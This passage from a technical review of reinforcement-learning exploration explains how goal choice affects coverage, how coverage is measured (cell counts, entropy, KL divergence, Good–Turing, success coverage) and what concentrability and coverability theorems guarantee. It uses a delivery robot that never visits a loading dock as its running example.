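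The agent still explored effectively. In the puzzle, the goal similarity of the states it visited most fell until it found the goal and rose afterwards, as the theory predicts. When the researchers replaced the short lists of numbers representing states with a table of independent similarity scores, one for each pair of states, the agent needed about 100 times as many samples to find the goal. The exploration therefore depended on the lists, which let learning about one pair of states affect others.

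The researchers also gave a patch of the maze the same representation as the goal in a neural-network version of the agent. The agent went there far more often, and frequently detoured through the patch even on successful trips. When they moved the agent to an unfamiliar starting position near the goal, it headed for the nearest region that resembled the goal, even if a shorter path led directly to the goal. An agent that has explored widely can therefore still act poorly from an unusual start if its representations are misleading at that point in training.

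Some of the results apply directly to places like the loading dock. In one maze, the researchers set the initial representations of two small patches at right angles to the goal's. The single-goal agent explored the areas around both patches but avoided the patches themselves. An agent that pursued a new random goal in each episode did visit them, but it explored less effectively overall and often got stuck in small regions. Its goals were random lists of numbers that did not have to match any place in the maze, so the comparison is not evidence against well-chosen goals.

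With an unreachable goal, the version without neural networks eventually covered the whole maze and then wandered at random, whereas Liu and colleagues' agent got stuck in a similar situation. The difference may be because a neural network extends what it learns to nearby states, so it can lower the goal similarity of places the agent has never visited. Bastankhah and colleagues see this generalisation as an advantage because the agent doesn't have to search exhaustively, but it is a risk for an agent that may later end up in one of the places it skipped.

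Their coverage measurements illustrate the trade-off. They compared the share of cells visited in 300,000 steps by the standard single-goal agent, which uses neural networks, and by an agent that received a novelty bonus.

| Maze | Cells | Single-goal agent | Novelty-bonus agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Four rooms | 121 | 90% | 82% |
| Random signal added in one room | 371 | 36% | 91% |
| Extra direction of movement, irrelevant to the goal | 1,331 | 40% | 65% |

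Bastankhah and colleagues count the low figures as a success because the agent did not waste time on states unrelated to its goal. But it left about 800 cells unvisited in the maze with the extra direction. The dock is irrelevant in the same way, because the robot never needs to go there for an ordinary delivery.

The theory also led to a variant meant for safety. The researchers set the representation of every state in one room to −ψ(g), the negative of the goal's representation. The agent then avoided that room during and after training, and found other routes to the goal. This could keep a robot away from a known hazard, but the designer has to identify the hazard first. The agent also loses the chance to learn how to get out, so a robot pushed into a forbidden dock by a blocked corridor would have no experience of leaving.

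### Extensions and a partial replication

*Hyperspherical Contrastive Representations Unlock Planning and Exploration* (Park, Son and colleagues, 2026) tested single-goal training again in two mazes with a simulated four-legged robot. The goal stayed at the farthest location throughout training and testing. Plain contrastive reinforcement learning had some success, while soft actor-critic with hindsight relabelling had none. This agrees with the earlier finding that the algorithm matters.

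C-Slerp, the paper's own method, did best. It calculates representations between those of the current state and the goal, and the agent pursues these as waypoints. The designer's goal stays fixed, but the behavioural goals vary without anyone having to choose them by hand. The only other method with any success, L3P, also plans through waypoints.

Plain contrastive reinforcement learning can fail on longer tasks. It never managed to stack five cubes with a gripper, and neither did any of the other methods that Park and colleagues compared with C-Slerp. C-Slerp learned to build the tower without any easier goals from the designer.

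Two other papers extend the approach. Nimonkar, Shah and colleagues (2025), in *Self-Supervised Goal-Reaching Results in Multi-Agent Cooperation and Exploration*, gave groups of agents a shared goal and observed both cooperation and exploration, with no explicit mechanism for exploring. Mohamed, Ji and colleagues (2026), in *Temporal Representations For Exploration*, used similar representations to guide exploration without any outside reward. Eysenbach worked on the original method and co-authored both papers, as well as the studies by Bastankhah and Park and their colleagues, so none of this work is independent replication.

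In contrastive methods, the networks learn little about states that take many steps to reach, because these seldom appear among the sampled future states. *ViSA* (2026) addresses this by generating additional states related to those the agent has visited, emphasizing ones that are hard to reach. This widened the range of states in the training samples, though generating a state is not the same as visiting it.

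### What "fixed" leaves open

An agent trained on a fixed goal distribution, even one with a single goal, can explore widely or little, depending on how hard the goals are to reach and how it explores. The delivery robot stops visiting the dock because its goals are easy to reach and it explores only through occasional random moves. If it instead used contrastive learning and had one distant goal that it couldn't yet reach, it might search the dock before finding a route to that goal. If the goal were a nearby office, it might never reach the dock, whichever algorithm it used.

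Varied goals do not guarantee exploration either. In the arm tasks, training on graded goals led to less success on the single hard goal than training on that goal alone, even though the graded goals were more varied. Exploration depends on whether the goals and the algorithm together keep sending the agent to states it has not visited.

Even a wide search may leave little lasting competence. The agent of Liu and colleagues stored a million moves, or 8,000 episodes if each lasted 125 moves, as the random policy's did in the arm tasks. The peg agent first succeeded after almost 16,000 episodes on average, by which time the data from its earliest exploration would have been gone. It then explored less and less, so what it still knew about places off its route would depend on what the network retained.

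## How is coverage measured in experiments?

Researchers use "coverage" for several quantities, and the same agent can score well on one and badly on another. Suppose that after training, the delivery robot spreads its time evenly over the 60 cells on its routes, can reach any of them on request, and never enters the 40 cells of the loading dock. Its scores would be as follows.

| Measure | Meaning | Robot's score |
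|---|---|---|
| Cell coverage | Share of the building's cells that the robot enters | 60% |
| Success on typical goals | Share of ordinary deliveries that it completes | 100% |
| Success on uniform goals | Average success when every cell is equally likely to be the goal | 60%, if it can't reach any dock cell |
| Entropy | How evenly it spreads its visits, as a share of the maximum | 89% |
| Forward KL divergence | Mismatch with an even spread over all 100 cells, where 0 is a perfect match | Infinite |
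| Good–Turing estimate | Estimated chance that the next observation is of a new cell | 0% |

### Counting visited cells

The most direct method is to divide the environment into cells and measure the share the agent has entered. This requires knowing how many cells the agent could enter. An alternative is to count the unique positions occupied since training began, as Liu and colleagues did for the objects in their robot-arm tasks. That total can never fall, so the dock cells still count even if the robot entered them only in its first hour of training.

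A cell that the agent entered once counts as much as one it entered 10,000 times, so the score depends heavily on the number of test episodes. If a policy enters cell c in a share p(c) of episodes, its expected coverage after N independent episodes is

(1/C) · Σ [1 − (1 − p(c))^N],

where the sum runs over all C cells. A cell that the agent enters in 2% of episodes has a 2% chance of counting after one episode, 64% after 50 and almost 100% after 500. Running an unchanged policy for longer therefore raises its score.

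The score also depends on the size of the cells. If a researcher divided the robot's building into quarters, the robot would score 100% as long as its routes touched each quarter. If the researcher instead split each original cell into four and the robot always kept to the right-hand half of the corridor, it would score 30%.

### The ROVER protocol

Pratticò, Novelli and colleagues (2026), in *Reward-free Pretraining for Reinforcement Learning via Occupancy Coverage Maximization*, settled these choices explicitly. Their method, ROVER, trains an agent without any reward to spread its visits widely, so that it can later find rewards that are hard to come across. In one test, the agent pushed a ball around a U-shaped maze in four directions. It observed either the ball's position and velocity or a series of images. The researchers measured coverage in four steps:

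1. They trained each policy for 250,000 time steps and kept only the final version.
2. They used three starting positions and trained three policies from each, which gave nine policies per method.
3. They ran each policy for 50 episodes, with its usual randomness in choosing actions, and calculated the share of grid cells that the ball entered at least once.
4. They repeated the third step with three random seeds, averaged the results for each policy, and reported the mean and standard deviation over the nine policies.

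| Method | What it encourages | Coverage from images | Coverage from position and velocity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random policy | Nothing | 75.9 ± 12.2% | 75.9 ± 12.2% |
| CIC | Skills that are easy to tell apart | 20.5 ± 10.6% | 82.0 ± 7.2% |
| SMM | Visits that match a target distribution | 25.2 ± 14.4% | 60.1 ± 18.9% |
| ICM-APT | States far from others in the data | 65.0 ± 27.8% | 65.3 ± 11.8% |
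| MAXENT | High entropy of visited states | 17.5 ± 11.7% | 19.9 ± 12.1% |
| RND | States that a network predicts badly | 23.6 ± 12.3% | 47.7 ± 18.1% |
| ROVER | Visits spread over dissimilar states | 81.3 ± 6.3% | 83.2 ± 4.6% |

ROVER came first in both columns. The random policy came second when the agents saw images, and third, behind CIC, when they saw position and velocity. Random movement already reaches three-quarters of the cells, so this maze can't separate good explorers very well. ROVER's lead over CIC in the last column is also smaller than either method's variation between runs.

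### Which variables count

The ball's full state has four numbers, two for position and two for velocity, but Pratticò and colleagues counted only position. A ball at rest in a cell and a ball moving quickly through it therefore count as the same location, although the policy had information about velocity when it chose its actions. If they had also divided each component of velocity into ten ranges, every position cell would have become 100 smaller cells, and the score would have stayed the same or fallen.

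Leaving out velocity is reasonable for finding places in a maze, but less so for studying rare failures. A policy might handle every corridor well at low speed and crash whenever it enters one fast. The delivery robot's cell coverage similarly leaves out its goal: the robot enters 60% of the cells, but ordinary deliveries cover at most 36% of the cell-goal pairs.

Including every variable can be too strict. In *Environment Agnostic Goal-Conditioning, A Study of Reward-Free Autonomous Learning*, Åström, Topp and Malec (2025) trained an agent to drive an underpowered car up a hill. Each goal specified both a position and a velocity, but the original task only required the car to pass a certain position, at any speed. The agent's goals therefore left out many ways of completing the task.

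### Training history or final policy

Pratticò and colleagues scored the final policy because agents often discover places and then stop going there. One of their environments was a central room with narrow corridors to rooms on each side. Several of the methods compared with ROVER visited different rooms during training, but at any one time their policies tended to concentrate on a single region. In a row of five rooms, the other methods all explored every room during training, but their learned policies did not reliably revisit them all. ROVER's final policy could revisit the whole environment with about a tenth of the samples ROVER had needed to explore it from scratch.

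Coverage over all of training shows which states the network could have learned from, if the data were kept, while coverage by the final policy shows which states the agent will meet if nothing disturbs it. A robot that entered the dock only in its first hour of training would score higher on the first measure than on the second, but neither would show whether it can still get out.

Two datasets that cover the same cells can differ greatly in how useful they are for training. Pratticò and colleagues trained new agents only on the data each exploration method had collected. CIC and ROVER had reached similar parts of the environment, but CIC's visits were more even, while ROVER had more data from near the start and from the corridors between rooms. With CQL, an algorithm that is cautious about actions with little data, an agent trained on ROVER's data reached a goal in the fifth room in 26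 steps, while one trained on CIC's data never reached it. With another algorithm, DDPG, CIC's data gave the better average result for the same goal, though results varied widely between runs. Cell coverage can't explain either result because it ignores how often the agent visited each cell.

Researchers can also report how long an agent takes to reach a given level of coverage. ROVER's criterion was visiting at least 95% of the states within 20 test episodes. Training took about 2,800 steps in an environment with 43 states and 10,800 in one with 153. Across the five sizes tested, it took between 63 and 74 steps per state. However, an agent can meet this criterion in the largest environment while missing seven states every time, and it could fail in those states.

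### Entropy and nearest neighbours

Entropy takes account of how often the agent visits each state. If d(s) is the share of visits to state s, the entropy is

H = −Σ d(s) · log d(s).

Entropy is highest, at log N, when the agent visits all N states equally often. Using natural logarithms, the robot's entropy is log 60 ≈ 4.09 and the maximum for the building is log 100 ≈ 4.61. Dividing the first by the second gives the 89% in the table. Because of the logarithm, this score can be much higher than the share of cells visited. A robot that spread its visits evenly over only ten of the 100 cells would still get 50%.

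Entropy depends heavily on how visits are distributed among familiar cells. If the robot spent half its time at a charging point and divided the rest evenly among its other 59 cells, its entropy would fall from 89% to 59% of the maximum, even though it would still enter the same 60 cells. If it instead spent 1 step in 100,000 in the dock, its entropy would barely change.

ROVER is based on a related quantity, the *Rényi entropy of order 2*, which equals −log Σ d(s)². The sum Σ d(s)² is the chance that two randomly chosen visits are to the same state, so its inverse can be read as an effective number of states. That number is 60 for the robot that spreads its time evenly and about 4 for the one that spends half its time charging.

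These formulas need a finite list of states, so researchers can impose a grid on continuous ones. *Skew-Fit* (Pong, Dalal and colleagues, 2020) used an 11 by 11 grid to measure the entropy of the goals that an agent set for itself in a four-room environment. Most goals stayed near the start when the agent drew them evenly from its past experience, but they became almost uniform when it gave more weight to rarely visited states. The environment was 11 units wide, so each cell was one unit across, and the measurement could not detect differences within a cell.

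A *nearest-neighbour estimate* avoids the grid. The researcher takes n visited states and finds the distance r(i) from each to its k-th nearest neighbour among the others. In D dimensions, the estimated entropy is

(D/n) · Σ log r(i) + a constant that depends on n, k and D.

If the states are close together, the distances are short and the estimate is low. If all the distances in a two-dimensional space double, the estimate rises by 2 · log 2 ≈ 1.39. ICM-APT in the table above uses this kind of estimate to reward exploration.

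The estimate depends on the units, since measuring velocity in centimetres instead of metres per second changes which states are neighbours. It also fails if enough states repeat exactly, as the robot's cells do, because the distance is then zero and its logarithm is minus infinity. The sum includes only visited states, so a region the agent has never entered adds nothing to it. For example, the estimate for the robot's 60 cells would be the same whether or not the building had a dock.

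High entropy during training also doesn't guarantee that the final policy will cover much of the state space. MAXENT is designed to produce high entropy, yet its final policies reached only about a fifth of the maze. Pratticò and colleagues attribute results like this to changes in the set of under-visited states as the data grow, which keep shifting the policy from one region to another.

### Forward and reverse KL divergence

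Another approach is to choose a target distribution and measure how far the agent's visits are from it. The usual measure is the *Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence*, which gives different results in its two directions. If u is the target and d is the distribution of visits, then

forward KL = Σ u(s) · log [u(s)/d(s)],

reverse KL = Σ d(s) · log [d(s)/u(s)].

The forward KL divergence averages over the target distribution, so it is infinite if the agent misses a single state that the target includes. Unvisited states add nothing to the reverse KL, which averages over the agent's own visits. When the target is uniform over N states, the reverse KL equals log N − H, where H is the entropy of the agent's visits, so the two measures contain the same information.

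The table shows what happens as the robot spends more time in the dock, with its visits spread evenly within the dock and evenly among the other 60 cells.

| Share of time in the dock | Forward KL | Reverse KL | Entropy (share of maximum) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Infinite | 0.51 | 89% |
| 1 in 100,000 | 3.93 | 0.51 | 89% |
| 1 in 100 | 1.18 | 0.46 | 90% |
| 40 in 100 | 0 | 0 | 100% |

Only the forward KL clearly distinguishes a robot that never enters the dock from one that occasionally does. Theorists' concentrability coefficient, covered in the next section, can become infinite for the same reason. But an infinite score doesn't show whether the agent has missed one cell or 40, or whether it is getting closer to them. In practice, researchers often estimate d with a smooth model that never gives exactly zero. The score is then finite, but it depends partly on the model's estimates for places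 where it has no data.

Some other distances from the uniform distribution stay finite. Pratticò and colleagues show that the sum of squared differences is

Σ (d(s) − 1/N)² = Σ d(s)² − 1/N,

so an agent that minimises Σ d(s)² gets as close as it can to uniform, by this measure, without needing to know N. For the robot, the distance is 1/60 − 1/100, or about 0.007. Like entropy, it hardly changes when the robot starts to make very rare visits to the dock.

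The choice of target distribution can matter even more than the direction of the KL. Pitis and colleagues compare the goals an agent has achieved with the goals its designer wants, using the forward KL from the desired goals to the achieved ones. This is finite only if the agent has reached every desired goal. The reverse KL would be useless for many tasks because the agent always counts as having achieved its starting position. If the designer never asks for that position, the reverse KL is infinite however well the agent performs.

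Suppose the robot's designer wants it to deliver to six offices equally often. If the robot's visits are spread evenly over 60 cells, the forward KL from this goal distribution to the visits is log(60/6) ≈ 2.3. The dock no longer affects the forward KL because its target probability is zero.

This affects training if an agent uses the score to decide when to stop exploring. In the OMEGA method of Pitis and colleagues, an agent pursues the designer's goals with probability

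α = 1 / max(KL − 3, 1)

and otherwise chooses its own. While some desired goals remain out of reach, the KL is infinite and α is 0, so the agent only explores. Once the KL falls to 4 or below, α is 1. At 2.3, the robot would devote every episode to the six offices, with the dock still unvisited.

### Estimating what the data have missed

Cell coverage and the forward KL from the uniform distribution both require the researcher to know which states exist. The *Good–Turing estimate*, developed by the statistician I. J. Good from an idea of Alan Turing's, does not. Its usual applications include estimating how likely a survey is to find a new species. From n independent observations, the estimated chance that the next one will be of something new is

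N₁ / n,

where N₁ is the number of states seen exactly once. The reasoning is that if many states have turned up only once, there are probably many others that have not turned up yet.

Successive positions of the robot are not independent, so a researcher might record one randomly chosen moment from each of 10,000 training episodes. Each of the 60 cells would appear about 167 times and none would appear just once, so the estimate would be zero. This is almost exactly right for training, because with the random moves described earlier, the robot enters the dock only about once in 64,000 episodes. If it then spends five of its 50 moves there, the chance that a randomly chosen moment falls in the dock is about 1 in 640,000.

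But the estimate applies only to situations drawn in the same way as the data. In normal deployment, where a blocked corridor occasionally diverts the robot, the chance is 1 in 20,000. If the corridor closed for repairs and diverted the robot in every episode, the chance would be ½. The training data, and therefore the estimate, would be the same in all three cases.

The estimate also depends on how the researcher defines a state. If the researcher records the robot's position to many decimal places, every observation is unique, N₁ equals n, and the estimated chance of seeing something new is 100%. That estimate is correct, but to get a useful one the researcher has to group similar positions together.

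### Visited or mastered

An agent may pass through a place without being able to go there on request. Pong and colleagues express the difference with the *mutual information* between the goal G and the state S in which the agent ends an episode,

I(S; G) = H(S) − H(S given G).

Two robots can have the same entropy H(S) and the same cell coverage but differ in the mutual information between the goal G and the final cell S. Suppose the first robot ignores its goal and ends each episode in one of 60 cells, chosen uniformly at random. Knowing the goal doesn't make the final cell easier to predict, so H(S) and H(S given G) are both log 60 and the mutual information is zero. The second robot always ends in the cell it was told to reach. If the goals are spread evenly over the 60 cells, H(S) is still log 60, but H(S given G) is zero, so the mutual information is log 60.

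Many researchers measure goal-reaching directly. Florensa and colleagues, who call average success over goals "coverage", draw the test goals uniformly for simplicity but note that any other distribution would do. This choice decides whether the robot scores 60% or 100%. Castanet, Sigaud and Lamprier (2025), in *Imagine Beyond!*, use a version called *success coverage*,

S(π) = (1/M) · Σ P(the agent comes within a distance δ of g),

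where the sum runs over M test goals g spread evenly over the state space. A larger δ makes the test easier, just as larger cells raise cell coverage.

An average over goals can hide changes in success on individual goals. Åström and colleagues tracked success on each goal while agents that received no reward chose their own goals. In Frozen Lake, a small grid where the agent often slips sideways, average success soon became fairly steady, but success on individual goals fluctuated wildly. Some of this could be due to chance, since slipping makes both learning and testing less predictable. But success on individual goals was also unstable in the hill-climbing task, where the same action in the same state always has the same result. The researchers suggest that the agent may have been forgetting how to reach goals it had already learned. A designer who tests one policy and deploys a slightly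 later one therefore can't assume that it will fail on the same goals, even if average success stays the same.

Tracking individual goals also shows when a 100% average is unrealistic. In the Cliff Walking task, 10 of the 48 positions are part of a cliff, and an agent that steps on one returns to the start. The best possible average is therefore 38/48, or about 79%, and the agents reached it. Someone who saw only the average might conclude that the agents still had a fifth of the task to learn. In Frozen Lake, the highest achievable success rate differs from goal to goal because the agent can slip.

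These tests usually begin from the agent's normal starting positions. A robot that can drive into the dock on request may have learned the three entry moves without practising the way out. To test for the failure in our example, we would need to start the robot in the dock and give it an ordinary delivery. Dash's test of every start against every goal would include this case, but it took 4,032 pairs for 64 cells and would take 9,900 for the robot's 100 cells.

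*Online Self-Training for Co-Adaptation in Hierarchical Diffusion Policies* measures coverage by the spread of successful starting situations. It describes each situation by the position of the robot arm, the positions and orientations of the objects, the state of the lights, and how far a drawer and a slider are open. It then plots the situations on a plane using principal component analysis, which finds the directions in which data vary most. The measure is the area of the *convex hull*, the shape a rubber band would take if stretched around all the points. As described earlier, this area rose to 94.5 over three rounds of training.

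A convex hull includes everything between its outermost points, whether the agent succeeds there or not. If the robot could complete deliveries from the four corner cells of a square building, the hull would contain the whole building, including the dock. The area also has no natural maximum, so we can't tell from 94.5 how much is missing. In the main version of the method, each round adds new successful episodes to the old ones. If the hull is drawn around all the starts in that dataset, using the same axes, it can't shrink even if the latest policy fails from some of them.

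### Images and high-dimensional states

Grids become impractical as the number of variables grows. Ten divisions per variable give 100 cells for a position on a floor, 10,000 for the ball's position and velocity, and 10¹⁴ for the angles and speeds of an arm with seven joints. No experiment could visit more than a tiny fraction of the arm's cells. Researchers therefore often build the grid from only a few variables, as in the ROVER protocol, and leave the others unmeasured.

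An image contains thousands of pixel values, and most combinations of them don't correspond to any real scene. Researchers can still measure cell coverage if the experiment runs in a simulator, because they can look up the agent's true position even when the agent can't. Castanet and colleagues also use the true position to measure success coverage. Their agents see only images and receive a reward when their internal representation of the current image is close to that of the goal. An agent could earn that reward in the wrong place if its representation confuses two locations, so the researchers check whether its true position is near the goal.

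Nearest-neighbour estimates can handle images if a neural network first reduces each one to a shorter list of numbers, but they then measure how spread out the images are in that network's representation. Pratticò and colleagues note that their own objective encourages even coverage of the learned representation, not of the original images. The problem is worse if the network learns from the agent's own data. As Castanet and colleagues explain, such a network may use most of its representation for frequently visited states. Even if the robot entered the dock, its network might then represent all 40 dock cells as nearly the same place, and the visits would add little to the score.

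Outside a simulator, testing on goals is usually the most practical option, but only on a small scale. In simulation, Pong and colleagues drew test images uniformly from all valid states and measured the final distance to the goal, a method they acknowledge is practical only in simulation. When they trained a real robot to open a door, they tested it on five goals after every seven and a half minutes of practice and judged by eye whether the door was at the right angle.

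The Skew-Fit paper also used a simpler measure in simulation, counting how often a robot arm picked up an object while exploring. The pickup rate stayed nearly constant throughout training for most methods but increased substantially with Skew-Fit. A count like this works with any kind of observation and doesn't require a list of states, but someone has to know in advance which event matters. If the delivery robot's designer already suspected the dock, a sensor at its entrance would be more informative than any of the general scores.

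## How does theory measure whether data cover what a policy will meet?

The scores in the previous section describe where an agent has been. Theorists also want to bound how much can go wrong when a policy goes elsewhere. They usually base this bound on a ratio, which is how often the policy meets each situation divided by how often the data contain it.

### Why a ratio appears

Let e(s, a) be the size of the error that a trained network makes about taking action a in state s. Training keeps the average error small over the data, in which the pair (s, a) has a share μ(s, a). For a policy that meets the pair with a different share, d(s, a), the average error is

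Σ d(s, a) · e(s, a) = Σ μ(s, a) · [d(s, a)/μ(s, a)] · e(s, a) ≤ C · Σ μ(s, a) · e(s, a),

where C is the largest value of d(s, a)/μ(s, a). The policy's average error is therefore at most C times the average error over the data. If the policy meets a pair that the data never contain, C is infinite and the bound is useless.

In an earlier example, the delivery robot entered the loading dock once in 10,000 episodes, and the dock made up 0.001% of its training data. Suppose another policy spends 1% of its steps there, spread over the dock in the same way, so the ratio in the dock is 1,000. If the network has an error of 1 throughout the dock and no error elsewhere, its average error is 0.00001 over the training data and 0.01 for the new policy. The bound is exact here because all the error is where the ratio is largest. If the error were the same everywhere, the two averages would be equal, so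 a ratio of 1,000 means only that the average error could be up to 1,000 times higher.

An error in the dock can also affect estimates elsewhere. Many algorithms calculate a state's value from their own estimate of the next state's value, a step called a *Bellman backup*. A wrong value for the first dock cell therefore makes the entrance's value wrong too, and the error can spread back along the route. *Generalisation in Multitask Fitted Q-Iteration and Offline Q-learning* (2025) uses a ratio to account for how these backups can amplify errors.

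### Concentrability and coverability

The full definitions of the coefficients treat each step of an episode separately and take the largest result. The formulas below leave out the step number.

The *concentrability coefficient* of a data distribution μ is

C(μ) = max dπ(s, a)/μ(s, a), over all policies π, states s and actions a,

where dπ(s, a) is the probability that policy π is in state s and takes action a. It is the largest ratio between how often some policy visits a pair and how often the data contain it. The robot's data score very badly. The dock has 40 cells and four moves, so 160 pairs share 0.001% of the data, and the average pair has a share of 1 in 16 million. Since some policy could be certain to make any one of those moves at a given step, C(μ) is at least 16 million.

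*Single-policy concentrability* considers only the best policy, whose visits are d⋆:

C⋆(μ) = max d⋆(s, a)/μ(s, a), over all states s and actions a.

C⋆(μ) measures how well the data cover what the best policy would do. Suppose the best route for a delivery takes ten moves, and the data come from a robot that follows this route except that it makes 10% of its moves at random. The robot makes each correct move with probability 0.925, and all ten with probability 0.925¹⁰ ≈ 0.46, so no ratio along the route can exceed 1/0.46, or about 2.2. The dock doesn't affect C⋆(μ), because the best policy for an ordinary delivery never goes there. The same data can therefore score very well on this measure and very badly on the previous one.

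*Pushforward concentrability* replaces the policy's visits with the environment's transition probabilities:

C_push(μ) = max P(s′; s, a)/μ(s′), over all states s and s′ and actions a,

where P(s′; s, a) is the probability that action a leads from s to s′. It compares the likelihood of reaching a state in a single move with that state's share of the data. The robot's moves always succeed, so P is 1 for the cell that a move leads to. The average dock cell has a share of 1 in 4 million, which makes C_push(μ) at least 4 million. Li (2025), in *Agnostic Reinforcement Learning*, notes that this coefficient is never smaller than ordinary concentrability for the same data, when both count only states. The reason is that a policy's chance of being in s′ is an average of the chances of moving there from wherever it was before.

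All three coefficients judge a particular set of data. Xie, Foster and colleagues (2022), in *The Role of Coverage in Online Reinforcement Learning*, introduced the *coverability coefficient*, which describes the environment:

C_cov = min C(μ), over all possible data distributions μ.

Coverability is the smallest concentrability coefficient that any data could achieve, even data designed with complete knowledge of the environment. For the robot, ignoring the count of entry moves, there are 100 × 4 = 400 pairs of a cell and a move. If the data contain every pair equally often, each has a share of 1/400. No policy can visit a pair with probability above 1, so the coefficient is at most 400. The data in hand have a coefficient of at least 16 million, so other data could cover the building far better.

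Xie and colleagues prove that coverability also equals

Σ max dπ(s, a),

where the maximum is over policies and the sum is over all pairs. This sum is small when different policies mostly visit the same places. It doesn't rise if the robot sees its surroundings through a camera, even if each cell can produce millions of different images, as long as every image reveals the cell.

Adding the goal to the state doesn't raise the limit either, even though it creates 40,000 combinations of cell, goal and move. For each goal, the sum over cells and moves is at most 400. The designer draws the goal independently of what the robot does, so the full sum is an average of these sums, weighted by the goals' probabilities p(g), and is also at most 400. A goal with p(g) = 0 contributes nothing to this average. If nobody sends parcels to the dock during training, low coverability therefore gives no information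 about deliveries to dock cells.

### What the theorems guarantee for fixed data

In the simplest setting, the algorithm keeps a separate estimate for every state and action. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* reports a result by Rashidinejad and colleagues from 2021: the number of samples needed to get within ε of the best policy's return is at most proportional to

S · H² · C⋆/ε²,

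where S is the number of states and H is the length of an episode. If C⋆ is infinite, no algorithm can guarantee an improvement on the policy that collected the data. Algorithms with guarantees of this kind are typically *pessimistic*, which means that they assign low values to actions with little data.

The robot's C⋆ of 2.2 easily meets the condition, but the guarantee is about average return. With ε = 0.01, the learned policy's delivery rate may be up to 1 percentage point below the best policy's. Failures in the dock lower the delivery rate by at most 0.01 percentage points in normal deployment, so a policy could satisfy the guarantee and still fail from every dock cell.

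The coefficient can also be too strict for evenly spread data. *Statistical Foundations of Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes a *clipped* version, which limits the best policy's share of any pair to 1/S before dividing. With the robot's 400 pairs equally represented, C⋆ can reach 400, while the clipped coefficient is at most (1/100)/(1/400) = 4.

Guarantees for neural networks need further assumptions, because the networks can't store a separate answer for every state. Fitted Q-Iteration, a standard algorithm for fixed data, repeatedly fits a function to the Bellman backups of its previous estimate. Xie and colleagues explain that it succeeds if concentrability over all policies is low and the function class is *Bellman-complete*, meaning that backing up any function in the class gives another function in the class. The number of samples needed then depends on the concentrability coefficient,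 the episode length, the desired accuracy and the size of the function class, but not directly on the number of states.

Bellman completeness is a strong assumption. Li notes that adding a single function to a class can violate it, so a larger network doesn't necessarily satisfy it better. According to *A Tutorial* (2025), which collects such results, having functions that can represent the value of every policy isn't enough, even if the data cover all policies.

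Covering only the best policy is weaker still. Liu, Snyder and Wei (2026), in *On the Complexity of Offline Reinforcement Learning with Q\*-Approximation and Partial Coverage*, asked whether it suffices when the function class is Bellman-complete and contains the best policy's true values. They proved that it doesn't, using an example with two branches:

- On branch B, the action recorded in the data is the best one.
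- On branch A, one of two other actions is best, but the data contain neither of them.

Both branches are equally valuable to an agent that knows what to do, so the learner can't use their values to choose and must find out which first move leads to branch B. That move earns a slightly higher immediate reward, and detecting the difference, Δ, takes about 1/Δ² samples. The learner could instead trace the moves through a large set of S intermediate states, but it needs roughly √S samples before it sees the same state twice. If Δ is 0.001 and S is 10¹², both methods take about a million samples, even though the coverage coefficient is at most 2.

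Branch A poses the same problem as the two hypothetical buildings with opposite docks. This problem becomes manageable under extra conditions, such as a clear gap in value between the best action and the next best. Liu, Snyder and Wei also used their approach to produce the first analysis of CQL, the cautious algorithm from the ROVER experiments, for function classes of this general kind.

Another option is to change which policy the data must cover. *Fast Rates for Offline Q-Learning with KL Regularization* (2026) penalises policies for departing from a reference policy and requires the data to cover only the best policy under that penalty. If the reference is the policy that collected the data, a stronger penalty keeps this best policy closer to situations in the data, so the robot would stay even closer to its usual routes.

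### What they guarantee for learning by interaction

An agent that collects its own data can in principle fill the gaps. Xie and colleagues proved that low coverability is enough for such an agent to learn efficiently, provided its function class is Bellman-complete. Their result concerns GOLF, an existing algorithm that retains every value function that is consistent with the data so far. Before each episode, GOLF picks the function that predicts the highest return and acts on it. If the prediction is wrong, the episode produces evidence against that function.

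Over T episodes, the total return that GOLF loses compared with the best policy is, with high probability, at most a constant times

H · √(C_cov · T · log(T · H · F/δ) · log T),

where F is the number of functions in the class and δ is the permitted probability of failure. The average loss per episode therefore shrinks roughly as 1/√T. GOLF achieves this without knowing which data distribution would be ideal.

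Low coverability shows that an environment is explorable, but it doesn't help an agent that explores badly. For example, a combination lock with two states at each step and four actions has a coverability of at most 8. GOLF's bound therefore grows only polynomially with the length of the lock, whereas exploring with occasional random moves takes exponentially long.

The proof also shows why success doesn't require visiting the dock. It treats a pair as unexplored until the expected number of visits reaches C_cov · μ⋆(s, a), where μ⋆ is the ideal data distribution. For each step of the episode, visits to unexplored pairs can add at most 2 · C_cov to the total loss, or 800 for the robot, no matter how many episodes it runs. The theorem holds even if some pairs stay unexplored forever, because a pair that the agent rarely visits hardly affects its return.

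The guarantee changes if the agent must prepare for any reward chosen later, a setting called *reward-free exploration*. A delivery from the loading dock to an office then matters to the extent that the agent can reach the dock from its normal starts. *PAC Guarantees for Reinforcement Learning* (Steier, 2026) collects bounds for this setting. When the agent keeps a separate estimate for each state, preparing for any reward multiplies the bound by an extra factor of S, which is 100 for the robot's 100 cells.

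Single-policy concentrability has no useful equivalent for interactive learning. Data collected by the best policy give C⋆ = 1 in every environment, so the smallest possible value doesn't distinguish easy environments from hard ones. Low coverability isn't always enough for efficient learning. Li studied learners that choose from a given set of policies, which may not contain the best one, and that have no class of value functions. In a case Li constructed, coverability stays constant but the number of samples needed grows exponentially with episode length, even if the learner can test any action in any state.

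Later papers apply coverability to other settings. *Outcome-Based Online Reinforcement Learning* (2025) uses it for agents that receive feedback only on the outcome of an episode, and *Towards Differentially Private Reinforcement Learning with General Function Approximation* (2026) uses it for agents that must protect the privacy of their training data.

### L1-coverage, a measure to optimise

Coverability doesn't tell an agent where to go next. Amortila, Foster and Krishnamurthy (2024), in *Scalable Online Exploration via Coverability*, proposed a measure that an agent can optimise directly. The agent has a set of policies and picks one at random for each episode. If p denotes this mixture and dp its visits, its *L1-coverage* is

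Ψ(p) = max Σ dπ(s, a) · dπ(s, a)/[dp(s, a) + ε · dπ(s, a)],

where the sum is over states and actions, the maximum is over policies π, and lower is better. Instead of the largest ratio, it uses the average ratio that policy π would meet. The term with ε prevents any ratio from exceeding 1/ε, even for a pair that the mixture never visits.

The table below applies the formula to the robot's training data, where 0.001% of steps are in the dock, and to two other policies. All three spread their visits in the same way within the dock and within the usual routes.

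| Policy's share of steps in the dock | Largest ratio | Average ratio (ε = 0) | Average ratio (ε = 0.01) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 1,000 | 11 | 1.9 |
| 90% | 90,000 | 81,000 | 90 |

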